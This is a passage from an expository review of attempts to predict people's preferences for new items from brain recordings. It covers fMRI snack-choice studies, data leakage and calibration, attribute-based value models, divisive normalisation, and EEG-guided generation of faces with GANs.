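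Suppose the training pairs show that a woman prefers chocolate to an apple and an apple to crisps. If we assume her preferences are transitive, we can predict without scanning her that she will choose chocolate over crisps. The model can also make this prediction without measuring value. With so many voxels, there is a good chance that one happened to respond strongly only to chocolate, another only to the apple and a third only to the crisps. LASSO can give these voxels weights of 1, 0 and −1. The model then ranks the three snacks correctly by identifying each one, although none of the three voxels tracks value, and it has no basis for ranking a fourth snack.

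This is a form of leakage, meaning that the training data contained information about the correct test answers. For the other 17 participants, the researchers put each snack in only one of 50 pairs, so the training choices contained no information about where either test snack ranked. They tested predictions of individual choices only on these 17 people.

With the new design, the model can't recognise a particular snack, but it can still recognise its type. A voxel that responds to anything brown and glossy could help the model predict whether someone will choose a new chocolate bar, but not which of two similar bars they will choose. An experimenter could measure how much a model depends on types by training it on everything except chocolate and then testing it on choices between chocolates.

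### How well it predicted

A prediction counts as a success if the person chose the snack that the model gave a probability above 50%. The expected success rate is the average of the higher probability in each pair. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the actual success rate should match the expected rate.

| What the model predicted | People | Success rate | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
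| Individual choices, all participants in the new design | 17 | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| Individual choices, the nine most predictable people | 9 | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| Individual choices, the other eight | 8 | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| Whether a group rates a new snack above the median | 27 | 73% | 79% |
| The same for a new group of people | 13 at a time | 60.3% | 79.7% |

The often-quoted 68% success rate covers only nine people, whom the researchers selected because the model had predicted their choices significantly better than chance. Success rates for individuals ranged from 44% to 76%.

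Smith and colleagues think that economists should care less about success rates than about calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between the predicted probabilities and how often people make the predicted choices. Resolution is high when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. A model that gives 50% to both snacks in every pair is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so it is useless for predicting choices. A model that gives 99% to one snack in each pair and is right 60% of the time has high resolution but very poor calibration.

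For the nine predictable people, calibration was fairly good. Among the fifth of predictions in which the model was least confident, it gave its favourite 54% on average, and people chose that snack 57% of the time. Among the most confident fifth, the figures were 93% and 84%. The researchers summarised the relationship with a straight line:

actual frequency = 0.118 + 0.775 × predicted probability

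With perfect calibration, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. The fitted line implies that when the predicted probability is 90%, people choose the snack about 82% of the time. A statistical test rejected perfect calibration, but the probabilities were clearly informative. For the other eight people, the slope was −0.02, so high-confidence predictions were right no more often than low-confidence ones. The model's average confidence was nearly identical in the two groups, so an experimenter couldn't use it to tell whose choices the model predicted poorly.

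To find out why success rates varied between people, the researchers compared them with how quickly people had answered the sweet-or-salty questions, how much their snack ratings varied and how much their heads had moved. They found no statistically significant correlation with any of these, but with 17 people a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

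Part of the split between the two groups may be luck. Random guessing would get 32 or more of 50 predictions right with probability 3.2%, and 31 or more with probability 5.9%, so the model needs 32 correct predictions to beat chance at the one-sided 5% level. It got 31 for two of the nine people. The paper counts these two results as significant, but by this exact calculation only the results for the other seven are.

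The success rates alone don't show that the method works for some people and fails for others. The model predicted at least 32 of 50 choices correctly for seven of the 17 people. That is far more than luck would produce, since an average of about 0.5 people would reach that threshold if the model did no better than chance for anyone. But if its true accuracy were 61.3% for everyone, each person would have about a 40% chance of reaching the threshold, so about seven would pass on average.

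The calibration slopes are better evidence of a real difference. Choosing the people with the most correct predictions should not, by itself, select people for whom the confident predictions were the correct ones, yet the two groups' slopes differ by 0.8, about three and a half standard errors. The method probably does work better for some people, though a second test with another 50 pairs would likely move several of the 17 from one group to the other. There is also no consistency ceiling to compare these results with, because these participants saw each pair only once.

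### What the model learned about the brain

When Smith and colleagues restricted the model to the ventral striatum and vmPFC, its predictions became less accurate. The fMRI signal in these two regions is noisy, and regions that respond to attention or arousal add information because their noise is partly independent. If someone finds chocolate exciting, several regions may respond to it, and combining their signals gives a better estimate than using any one of them.

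The way LASSO selects voxels helps prediction but makes the weights harder to interpret. If two voxels carry much the same information, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other, so a voxel with zero weight may still be relevant to the choice. A voxel with a positive weight may not contribute to the choice, since it may stand in for something the model left out. The researchers say that their purpose is prediction and caution against reading the weights as causal effects.

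They also tried the elastic net, a mixture of LASSO and ridge regression that is more likely to keep neighbouring voxels together and therefore produces clearer maps. The useful voxels were mostly in regions that earlier studies had linked to value and choice, including the ventral striatum, orbitofrontal cortex and insula. This suggests that the predictions did not depend mainly on irrelevant features such as the pictures' brightness, but it provides only a small part of the neural explanation that Kross asked for.

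### Predicting averages, and predicting for other people

Kross's wording doesn't specify whether to predict each person's preferences or the average across people. The average is easier to predict because averaging over 27 people reduces noise by a factor of about five, if each person's noise is independent.

Smith and colleagues averaged 27 participants' brain responses to each snack, and the ratings participants gave it after making their choices. They used ratings because each participant had chosen from different pairs, and the ratings agreed with people's choices at least 85% of the time. They trained the model on 98 snacks at a time and used it to predict whether the group would rate each of the remaining two above or below the median. It was right for 73 of the 100 snacks. This is a better result than the 68% for nine selected people, because no data were discarded for being hard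 to predict. The elastic net had the same success rate and was better calibrated, with a slope of 0.87 that was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

The best group result, 77%, came from keeping the top 0.5% of voxels. The researchers instead kept the top 1%, as they had for individuals, to avoid choosing the best-performing setting for each analysis. When the model predicted the average ratings themselves, it explained 20% of the variation between snacks. It could distinguish popular snacks from unpopular ones, but would often have put two closely ranked snacks in the wrong order.

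The last test was whether a model fitted to some people works for others. If it did, an experimenter could scan a new group and predict its preferences without first collecting any of its choices. The researchers trained the model on 14 participants and tested it on the other 13, again with new snacks, and repeated this for 200 random divisions of the 27. Success fell to 60.3% while the expected rate stayed near 80%, making it about 20 percentage points too high for people outside the training group. The slope was 0.36, and predicted ratings explained 9% of the variation. The 200 divisions produced 20,000 predictions, but these amount to far fewer independent tests because they all came from the same 27 people and 100 snacks.

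Part of the loss probably comes from differences in anatomy. The researchers warped each person's brain images to fit a standard template and blurred them, so that a voxel in one person could correspond to its neighbours in another. Brains still don't line up exactly, so the 21 or so voxels that predict well in one person may lie a few millimetres away in the next. The paper does not report how well a model trained on a group predicts the choices of a single new person, which would be the hardest of these tests.

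### Cars, DVDs and packages

Smith and colleagues had two close predecessors. In *Neural Responses to Unattended Products Predict Later Consumer Choices*, Tusche, Bode and Haynes (2010) scanned two groups of people while they looked at pictures of cars. One group paid close attention to the cars, while the experimenters directed the other group's attention elsewhere. Activity patterns in the insula and medial prefrontal cortex predicted which cars people later said they would buy, equally well in both groups. If that is right, experimenters can record useful responses from people who aren't thinking about the products. A marketing blog reported the study under the title *Unconscious Buying*, which overstates it because the choices were hypothetical.

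In *Choice from non-choice*, Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) first scanned people while they decided whether to play lotteries, and used those scans to locate the parts of each person's striatum and medial prefrontal cortex that responded to value. The participants then passively viewed goods such as DVDs, CDs and stationery. Afterwards, outside the scanner, they made real choices between every possible pair of items, twice. Activity in the two regions during passive viewing predicted these choices.

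Neither study tested its predictions on a separate set of items, as Smith and colleagues point out. This seems a bigger concern for the study of cars, because a classifier trained on whole patterns of activity could learn to recognise individual cars, much as the snack model recognised individual snacks. Levy and colleagues fixed their regions in advance with a different task, so their method had little opportunity to memorise items. But their participants had to make a purchase decision about one of the goods every few trials, so they may have treated the passive trials as practice for buying. Smith and colleagues report a modestly higher success rate on what they consider a harder task.

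Choices between look-alike stimuli appear to be harder to predict than choices between snacks. In the study of package designs described earlier, Van der Laan and colleagues predicted choices with 61.2% accuracy in the best of the brain regions they examined. The best of several noisy results tends to be too high, so the same region would probably score lower on new packages.

In 2015, Ariel Telpaz, Ryan Webb and Dino Levy used EEG, which is cheaper than fMRI. They recorded brain activity while people viewed products one at a time and found that activity at a single electrode near the front of the head predicted later choices between the same products. The larger the difference in brain activity between two products, the more accurate the prediction, as the logit rule implies if the activity carries information about value. So the basic finding does not depend on fMRI. But here too, the participants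 had already seen the products, so the result does not show that the method would work on new ones.

### How a useless model gets a good score

The snack model's name-tag error is hard to spot because the researchers kept the training and test pairs apart. A more common mistake is to use the test answers when choosing voxels. Smith and colleagues avoided this by repeating their 1% screening for each group of 48 training pairs. Screening once on all 50 pairs and then cross-validating the model on the remaining voxels would have been quicker, but those voxels would have been selected partly because they happened to match the choices in the test pairs.

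The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, simulates the mistake of selecting predictors on all the data before cross-validating. The simulated data have 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and 5,000 predictors that are pure noise, so the true error rate is 50%. If an analyst first picks the 100 predictors that best match the classes across all 50 cases, cross-validation gives an error rate of about 3%. A brain scan has nine times as many predictors as this simulation, so the temptation to narrow them down first is greater.

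The remedy is to use only the training set for every step that involves the choices. These steps include choosing voxels, setting λ and deciding which participants to keep based on their success rates. Subtracting the average response to all snacks doesn't use the choices, so it can safely include the test snacks. A simple check is to shuffle a participant's choices at random and rerun the entire analysis. The success rate should fall to about 50%, and if it stays at 65%, information about the test choices has leaked into training.

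Even a test on unseen items can mislead if it is small. A success rate of 68% on 50 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. An experimenter needs about 150 test pairs per person to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the one-sided 5% level, that a model with 60% accuracy does better than chance. Those pairs would require 300 new snacks, and showing each snack three times with the timings that Smith and colleagues used would take nearly three hours in the scanner. Pooling results from many people is more practical. It can show that the method works on average, but not which people it works for.

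### Would the same scan give the same answer twice?

A measurement should also give similar results when repeated. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues combined 90 experiments in which a total of about 1,000 people did the same fMRI task in two sessions. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores due to stable differences between people. It would be 1 if each person's score was the same in both sessions, and 0 if the two sessions were unrelated. The average was about 0.4, which is usually considered poor. In two newer datasets covering 11 common tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.49.

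Given these results, a stronger response in one woman's ventral striatum is little evidence that she likes chocolate more than another woman does. The results are less of a problem for predicting one woman's ranking of snacks, which depends on differences between responses within her own brain. Those differences can be consistent even when comparisons between people are not. Philip Kragel and colleagues replied to Elliott in 2021 that measures combining many voxels can be much more reliable than the average activity of a single region, which favours models like the one used for snacks.

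The relevant figure for Kross is how consistently a person's brain ranks the same items from one showing to the next. Suppose that the reliability of the response to a single showing is 0.1. By a standard formula, the reliability of an average over k showings is

0.1k/(1 + 0.1(k − 1))

Three showings raise the reliability to 0.25, and the 24 that Seak and colleagues used for each combination of milkshakes raise it to 0.73. But showing 100 snacks 24 times at 11 seconds each would take more than seven hours. Responses also tend to weaken when people see the same picture repeatedly, so the real gain would be smaller than the formula gives. Training a model requires many items and ranking similar ones requires precise measurements, but an hour of scanning is too short for both.

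### Seventy analyses of one experiment

The result can also depend on who analyses the scan. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people, taken while they accepted or rejected gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum of money and losing another. The teams tested nine hypotheses about which brain regions respond to gains and losses and reported a yes or no for each, but no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

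Only 37% of the teams reported that vmPFC activity rose with the size of the possible gain in one group of participants, and 21% reported this in the other, although the vmPFC is supposed to be the most dependable place to look for value. In the first group, 84% reported that activity there fell with the size of the possible loss. On average across the nine hypotheses, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. Their underlying brain maps were more alike than their conclusions, and much of the disagreement arose from decisions such as how much to smooth the images and what threshold to use for significance.

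Smith and colleagues made many such decisions. They used the scans taken 2.75 and 5.5 seconds after each picture appeared, threw out scans with unusually large variation, and chose LASSO over several alternatives. These choices are reasonable, but another laboratory could have reasonably made different ones. Of the screening thresholds they tried, 1% seems to have given the best result for individuals, although the success rate without any screening shows that choosing this threshold did not inflate the result much.

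Predictions can be checked against people's actual choices, whereas the 70 teams' brain maps could only be compared with one another. Prediction would therefore suit a prize competition. The organiser could publish the scans of everyone's responses to all the snacks, along with the choices for most of the pairs, and keep the remaining choices secret until every team had submitted its probabilities. Teams could then analyse the data however they liked, but couldn't tune their methods to the hidden choices.

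The hidden set would have to be large. If 70 teams guessed at random on 50 pairs, the best team would probably get at least 33 right (66%), which would look nearly as good as the snack model's score on its nine most predictable people. With 1,000 hidden pairs from 20 people, the best random guesser would score only about 53 or 54%.

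## Explaining how the value of a new item is built from its parts

Smith and colleagues predicted choices between snacks that were not used to train their model, but they first had to scan people looking at those snacks. Such a model can't be used to rank a snack that exists only as a recipe. Kross also wanted to know how the ordering came about. One common answer is that people divide an item into attributes, such as sweetness or colour, weight each attribute by its importance, and add up the results. If that is right, an experimenter who knows which attributes matter to someone can rank items that don't exist yet.

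### Attributes and weights

In its simplest form, the attribute model is

v = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where v is the item's value to one person, each a is the amount of an attribute the item has, and each w is the weight that person gives the attribute. Suppose a woman judges snacks only by how sweet and how healthy they are, each scored from 0 to 10. At first, her weights are 1 for sweetness and 0.2 for health. After a warning from her doctor, they are 0.6 and 0.5.

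| Snack | Sweetness | Health | Value before the warning | Value after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 8 | 2 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Apple | 5 | 9 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Apple slices dipped in chocolate | 7 | 6 | 8.2 | 7.2 |

Her ranking reverses, although the snacks are the same. In both rankings, the model places the dipped apple slices in the middle, even if she has never eaten them.

Separating weights from attributes helps explain odd choices. The smoker who avoided nicotine gum because he thought it was dangerous had a false belief about an attribute, and correcting it might change his choice. Someone who knew the gum was safe but disliked the taste would have a different weight, so information about its safety wouldn't change their choice.

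The model is also much easier to fit than one based on brain scans. With four attributes, an experimenter has to estimate only four weights and a constant, compared with Smith and colleagues' 45,000 voxels. But a good fit doesn't show that people value a snack by adding up its attributes. Fat and sugar might predict what people will pay only because they are correlated with something else, such as how filling the snack is. Brain data could help distinguish these explanations.

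### Nutrients in food

*The Neural Mechanisms of Value Construction* (Cross, 2022), a Caltech doctoral thesis, includes a food experiment that Cross published with Shinsuke Suzuki and John O'Doherty in 2017. Twenty-three hungry people lay in a scanner and bid between $0 and $3 for each of 56 foods, four times per food, in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. Afterwards, they rated how much fat, carbohydrate, protein, vitamins, sugar and sodium they thought each food contained for its weight. They didn't know while bidding that they would be asked for these ratings.

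Six nutrients can be combined into 64 models, counting the one with no nutrients. The researchers fitted each model to 55 of a person's 56 foods, predicted the value of the remaining one, and repeated this for every food. The best model used fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins. Sugar probably dropped out because people's ratings of sugar and carbohydrate were so similar. Picking the best of 64 models overstates its accuracy, but its predictions still beat chance after a correction for the number of models tried.

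People's beliefs about nutrients predicted their bids better than the true amounts or calories did, which makes sense because people can only act on what they believe. But liking a yoghurt may also lead someone to assume it is full of protein. The researchers thought it unlikely that participants could remember their bids and adjust six sets of ratings to match. However, this halo effect requires no memory or intention, because the person still likes the yoghurt when asked about its protein. A stronger test would be to change the belief, for instance by telling people that a bar has twice as much protein as they thought, and see whether their bids change by the amount the weight on protein implies.

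The researchers could decode a food's value from scans of activity in both the medial and lateral parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, but all four nutrients only from the lateral part. While people evaluated a food, the medial part became more closely coupled with the lateral areas that contained information about nutrients. The researchers suggest that the lateral part represents the nutrients and the medial part combines them into a value.

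Most of these analyses test the decoder on items it has already seen, a weakness that Smith and colleagues found in their own first attempt. They trained on three scanning runs and tested on the fourth, but each food appeared in two of the four runs, so the decoder could have learned to recognise cheese instead of fat. When they trained it on half of the foods and tested it on the other half, they could still decode fat, carbohydrate and vitamins in the lateral part, but the result for protein was not statistically significant. These results are weaker than the main result, but more relevant to new items.

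The primary visual cortex also contained information about the four nutrients, perhaps because salads and pies look different. The researchers found no sign of hue, contrast or six other simple visual features in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, so its nutrient signals probably don't just reflect how the pictures look. *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* found that activity in the region also reflected how much friction food produced in the mouth, even after the analysis removed the variation that friction shared with people's bids.

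### Features in paintings

A painting doesn't come with a list of its features, so researchers have to guess which ones matter. In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration over hierarchically structured visual features*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020) used software to measure low-level features, such as brightness contrast and the size of the picture's largest segment. For high-level features, they asked 13 people with experience of art to judge how abstract, dynamic and warm in colour each painting was, and whether its mood was positive or negative. Seven people in the laboratory rated how much they liked 1,001 paintings, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each. A version of LASSO, a regression method that drops less useful features, kept nine low-level features and the four high-level ones.

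The model predicted all seven laboratory participants' ratings of paintings it had not been trained on. It could also do this using weights from the other six participants or from the online group. It also predicted differences within a genre, so it had learned more than a preference for Impressionism over Cubism.

The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation r between predicted and actual ratings, which is hard to compare with a success rate for choices. If both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the model puts a random pair of paintings in the right order with probability

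½ + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to putting about 60% of pairs in the right order, and 0.5 to 67%. Even at 0.5, about a third of pairs are in the wrong order, and errors are more likely when the person likes the two items almost equally.

The online participants' weights fell into three clusters. Most people (78%) seemed to prefer scenery and Impressionism, 7% strongly preferred dynamic pictures such as Cubist ones, and 15% preferred abstract art and fields of colour. The last cluster gave concreteness a large negative weight, so a model with the majority's weights would tend to rank their favourites near the bottom.

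To avoid relying on their own list of features, the researchers also took an existing object-recognition neural network and retrained its last three layers on average ratings of the paintings. This network predicted people's ratings too. Its inner layers contained information about the features in the first model, with several simple ones clearest in the early layers and concreteness clearest in the later ones. But the network can reproduce people's taste without explaining where it came from, because, as Zhang and Kreiman point out in *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, it still had to learn from ratings that people supplied.

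Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, looked for the same steps in the brain. They scanned only six people, but each rated 1,000 paintings over four days, seeing each painting once. Early visual areas mostly reflected low-level features, and later ones increasingly reflected high-level features, though this was less clear in one participant. The parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex represented both kinds of feature. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with liking in all six people. While participants looked at a painting, the medial prefrontal cortex was coupled with the parietal and lateral prefrontal areas that represented features, but hardly at all with the visual areas.

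This resembles the result for food, where features are represented in one place and their combined value in another. However, the analysis can't show which way the information flows. For example, liking a painting might make someone look harder at its features.

The researchers also tested whether summing the features' separate effects was enough. They included products of pairs of features, which let the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, someone might like bright colours in an abstract painting but not in a portrait. The products improved predictions of people's ratings only modestly, so a simple sum may be a decent approximation for paintings.

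### Untasted foods and bundles

In *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories*, Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013) studied how people value foods they have never eaten. According to the review *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices in Obesity?*, participants chose between new combinations of familiar foods, such as tea-jelly and pea-mousse. They had no memory of tea-jelly, so they had to imagine it from what they knew about tea and jelly. An auction after the brain scan measured how much they valued each combination.

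The experiment used repetition suppression, the tendency of neurons to respond less to something they have just responded to. If seeing tea weakens the response to jelly, the two probably activate some of the same neurons. Barron and colleagues concluded that people construct the new food by activating several memories at once, in the hippocampus (a region important for memory) and the medial prefrontal cortex. This construction lasted only a short time. An experimenter who shows a new stimulus 24 times to get a clean signal may therefore average over different processes, since the brain might construct a value on the first showing and remember it on later ones.

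How much someone likes peas and mousse separately may not predict how much they like pea-mousse. Even when two items aren't blended, the combination can be worth less than one of its parts. In a study by Papageorgiou and colleagues, healthy monkeys would eat the vegetable on offer but usually preferred fruit alone to fruit with the vegetable.

In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) had 14 people make bids over three days. They bid up to $20 for single items, including foods, books and phone chargers, and for every possible pair of that day's 20 items. Cross sees this as the attribute model applied one level up, with the items as the attributes of the bundle.

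The average bid was $3.34 for a single food and $5.96 for a pair of foods, which is 11% less than twice the single bid. For pairs of other goods, the shortfall was 25%. The best straight-line fit across all bundles was

value of the bundle = $0.83 + 0.73 × first item + 0.73 × second item

By this formula, two items worth $5 each are worth $8.13 together, so someone would prefer a single item worth $9 to the pair. Adding the values would give $10 and predict the opposite choice.

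The formula also implies that two items worth $1 each are worth $2.29 together, more than their sum. This may partly be an artefact, because random error in the bids for single items lowers the slopes and raises the constant even if the true values add up. But random error shouldn't lower the average bid for a bundle, so the shortfall in the averages is better evidence that bundles are worth less than the sum of their items.

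A bundle can be worth less than the sum of its parts. A second bag of the same crisps is usually worth less than the first, and tea and coffee partly do the same job. In separate linear fits for each kind of bundle, two different foods worth $5 each are worth $8.62 together, two different non-food goods $7.20, and two copies of the same item $7.08. But a left shoe and a right shoe are worth far more together than apart. An attribute model needs extra terms for such interactions, and an experimenter can't estimate them from single items.

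### Dividing by the total

The formula that fitted the bundle bids best uses divisive normalisation, an idea that neuroscientists developed to explain responses in the visual system. Neurons can fire only so fast, yet people have to compare snacks on one occasion and houses on another. One way to fit both into the same range is to divide each value by the total of all the values present, plus a constant σ:

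zᵢ = vᵢ/(σ + v₁ + v₂ + …)

Suppose σ is 10. A $4 snack alone produces a signal of 4/14, or 0.29. In a pair with another $4 snack, each produces 4/18, or 0.22, so the pair produces 0.44 instead of the 0.57 that the two would produce separately. The combined signal is also less sensitive to changes in value. Adding $1 to the value of the single snack raises its signal by 0.048, but adding $1 to the value of one snack in the pair raises the combined signal by only 0.029. To predict bids, the researchers multiplied the combined signal by a fitted number and added a constant.

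The scans fit this pattern. In the vmPFC and two neighbouring areas, activity depended less strongly on value for bundles than for single items, even though the two kinds of trial were mixed at random. A $4 snack and a $4 bundle may then produce different signals, and an experimenter who ignored the difference could wrongly rank one above the other. But the weaker dependence on value would also appear if the brain adjusted to the range of values in each category, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Other curves that flatten out also fitted the bids better than a straight line.

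### When the other options matter

If the brain divides each option's value by the value of everything on offer, as divisive normalisation proposes, a third option should affect how people choose between the first two, even if they don't want it. Suppose σ is 2, option A is worth 5, option B is worth 4, and we multiply the signals by 20 before putting them into the logit rule. With only A and B available, the person chooses A 86% of the time. If the experimenter adds an option worth 3, A's share of the choices that go to A or B falls to 81%. This breaks Luce's axiom, because the third option has changed the odds between the other two.

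In 2013, Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported this effect in monkeys and in people choosing snacks. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues failed to find it in 2020 in two preregistered experiments, one of them a direct replication. Valuable third options attracted people's gaze, so Gluth's group argued that attention explains such choices better than normalisation. Glimcher, Louie and Ryan Webb, a co-author of the bundle study, replied that normalisation does influence choices among several options, and the two groups did not reach agreement.

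A related experiment makes even the direction of the effect harder to determine. In 2014, Bolton Chau and colleagues found that people chose less accurately between two gambles when a third, unavailable one was worth little, the opposite of what normalisation predicts. Gluth and colleagues could not replicate that result either. In 2020, Chau's group argued that both effects exist and depend on the values of the two available options. Any general effect on choice is probably small. Detecting the five-point drop in the example would take several hundred choices in each condition, and the drop would be smaller with a larger σ.

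The dispute has limited importance for Kross, because the formula divides every option's value by the same total and so never changes their order. But it can still make predicted choice probabilities poorly calibrated, even when there are only two options. With the same numbers, a person would choose an option worth 2 over one worth 1 about 98% of the time, but an option worth 9 over one worth 8 only 74% of the time. A model that assumes the same noise everywhere would be too cautious about the first pair and too confident about the second.

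Other context effects can reverse a preference. Suppose headphones A have a 20-hour battery and mediocre sound, while headphones B have a 10-hour battery and excellent sound. Adding a third pair that is slightly worse than A in both respects tends to make more people choose A. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect. Fixed weights can't explain it, because the third pair changes nothing about A or B. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin tested the effect widely in 2014. It appeared mostly when people read numbers describing the options, and largely disappeared when they saw pictures or experienced the options. Kross's test would use stimuli that people see or taste, and offering them two at a time would avoid third options altogether.

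### Other stimuli and other people

The weights are useful for new items only if they stay the same from one set of stimuli to another. To test this, Iigaya and colleagues had 382 new people rate 716 photographs of subjects such as landscapes, animals and food. A model trained on the photographs, using only low-level features, predicted ratings of the paintings. A model trained on the paintings also predicted ratings of the photographs, but less well, perhaps because the photographs were more varied.

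*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* found the same kind of transfer between two films. Models based on visual features predicted how beautiful people found each film from moment to moment, including for people and a film not used in training. Predictions for new people were less accurate for *Loving Vincent*, an animation made from oil paintings, than for *Home*, a documentary filmed from the air, so people probably agree more about landscapes than about art.

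Transfer between such broad sets shows that some features have a similar effect on many people, but it doesn't show that a feature's weight is always the same. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* cites experiments in which people preferred blue patches of colour to red ones, though they would presumably prefer red steak to blue. A straight-line model also implies that if some sugar improves coffee, more sugar always improves it further, which can't be right. Its predictions are safest for new items whose attributes lie within the range of the old items' attributes.

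Part of each person's taste also seems to depend on things the features leave out. In Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, O'Doherty says that this part may come from the meaning of a painting, past experiences or personal traits, and that learning about it may require studying each individual in detail. For example, someone may love a mediocre painting of a harbour because they grew up there, which we couldn't learn by measuring the painting's contrast.

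Kross's look-alike stimuli would make these gaps more serious. The 13 features distinguish a Cubist portrait from an Impressionist garden, but two versions of the same portrait that differ only in the sitter's expression could have nearly identical scores. An experimenter would need to find features that vary within the narrow set, such as the curve of the mouth, and to estimate new weights for them. The experimenter could start with other people's weights and adjust them using the person's own choices. This would take far fewer choices than starting from nothing, unless the person belongs to one of the minorities with the opposite taste.

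## Generating new stimuli and predicting which will be preferred

Image generators can now produce as many new, similar-looking items as Kross's test requires. Several research groups have connected generators to brain recordings, so that a person's responses to one set of pictures shape the next set. Few of these systems target people's preferences, though, and the one that comes closest was probably tested on fairly easy comparisons.

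### How a closed loop works

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One generates pictures and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, which pushes the first to produce increasingly realistic ones. After training, the GAN in the best-known experiments turns any list of 512 numbers (a latent vector) into a face, and similar lists produce similar faces. A particular combination of small changes to all 512 numbers, rather than a change to any single one, widens the smile. Adding more of that combination widens it further while leaving most of the face unchanged.

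A closed loop uses brain responses to search through these faces:

1. The generator makes a set of faces from random latent vectors.
2. A person looks at the faces while electrodes or a scanner record the response to each one.
3. A decoder, which the experimenter has already trained on other responses, classifies each response as wanted or unwanted.
4. A computer uses the classifications to estimate the latent vector of the face the person wants.
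5. The generator makes new faces near that estimate, and the person looks at those.
6. After several rounds, the person judges the final face alongside control faces, without knowing which is which.

The simplest way to do step 4 is to average the latent vectors of the wanted faces. If zᵢ is the latent vector of a face, and yᵢ is 1 when the decoder says "wanted" and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

ẑ = (y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)/(y₁ + y₂ + …)

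Suppose faces had only two features, a smile score and a hair-colour score. The person sees faces at (2, 1), (−1, 3) and (1, −1), and the decoder marks the first and third as wanted. Their average is (1.5, 0). Both faces have positive smile scores, so the average does too, but their hair-colour scores cancel out.

Averaging also makes up for a mediocre decoder. Suppose wanted faces have a smile score of 1, unwanted faces have −1, and every other feature varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. If the decoder picks 20 faces and gets 5 of them wrong, the average smile score is still 0.5, while the other features typically average within about 0.22 of zero. But averaging relies on the faces someone likes all being of one type. If a person likes both full beards and clean-shaven chins, the averaged face might have a patchy beard that they dislike.

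### Faces that fit a category

In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020) tried this update rule on categories that people mostly agree about. They showed 30 people two computer-generated faces per second and asked them to concentrate on faces that were, for example, blond, old or smiling. There were eight such tasks, and each sequence contained 20 faces that fitted the category and 50 that didn't.

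The decoder relied largely on the P300, a positive voltage towards the back of the head that often peaks 300 ms or more after a stimulus. It is larger when the stimulus is rare, new or relevant to what the person is doing. The difference between fitting and non-fitting faces peaked at 464 ms, at about 2.4 millionths of a volt. Given one face of each kind, the decoder scored the fitting one higher about 79% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance). Only faces that the decoder classified with at least 70% confidence went into the average.

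One to three months later, the participants came back, looked at 24 generated faces at a time, and selected all those that fitted a category. Neither they nor the assistant running the session knew how the computer had made each face. Participants selected 90% of the faces built from "wanted" responses, 2.5% of those built from "unwanted" ones, and 42% of those built after shuffling the decoder's answers. The 42% figure is the most useful comparison, because a random face will fit a category such as "female" about half the time.

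Generating images took too long to close the loop in this experiment, so the faces people saw didn't depend on their responses, and the researchers simulated the updates afterwards. Their paper also describes the training data in two different ways. According to one passage, they trained the decoder on 80% of the responses from each task and tested it on the other 20%. According to another, they trained the decoder for blond hair, for instance, on the six tasks that had nothing to do with hair colour, so no test face appeared in the training data. The second method would rule out the leakage that Smith and colleagues found with snacks. It would also mean that the decoder had learned to recognise the response to whatever the person was looking for, rather than anything specific to blond hair.

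The fast pace of the pictures creates another problem, because the response to one face overlaps with the response to the next. A fitting face never directly followed another fitting face, so the response to the previous face can help a decoder classify the current one. Ma, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *EEGFaceSem*, tested how much this matters on what appear to be the same recordings, judging by the participants' ages and numbers. A simple decoder had an AUC of 0.72, which fell to 0.60 when they cut each response off after 480 ms and used only faces with non-fitting faces before and after them. The cutoff also removed some real signal, because the P300 continues after 480 ms, so the true figure is probably between the two. A new experiment could avoid the problem by leaving gaps between faces.

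### Faces that one person finds attractive

In 2021, the Helsinki group turned to facial attractiveness, which depends on personal taste. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, 30 volunteers looked at generated faces and paid attention to the ones they found attractive. In *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images*, Spapé, Davis and colleagues (2021) used the EEG responses to produce new portraits for each person. The volunteers then judged these portraits against matched controls in a double-blind test, and the new portraits matched their preferences with a reported accuracy of over 80%.

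This is probably the closest published experiment to Kross's proposal. The researchers made new portraits for a particular person and committed to a prediction before that person saw them. Their method goes further than the snack experiment in that it needed no brain response to the new portraits.

However, the volunteers were deliberately looking for attractive faces. As Digital Trends pointed out in its report on the study, the meaning of the P300 depends on what the person has been asked to look for. If the volunteers had been told to find unattractive faces, the same signal would have marked those instead. The EEG therefore detects the result of a judgement that the volunteer is making on purpose. The portraits can still match the person's taste, because the judgement reflects it. But a good match is weak evidence that the decoder found a value signal, and it reveals little about how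 the brain arrived at the judgement.

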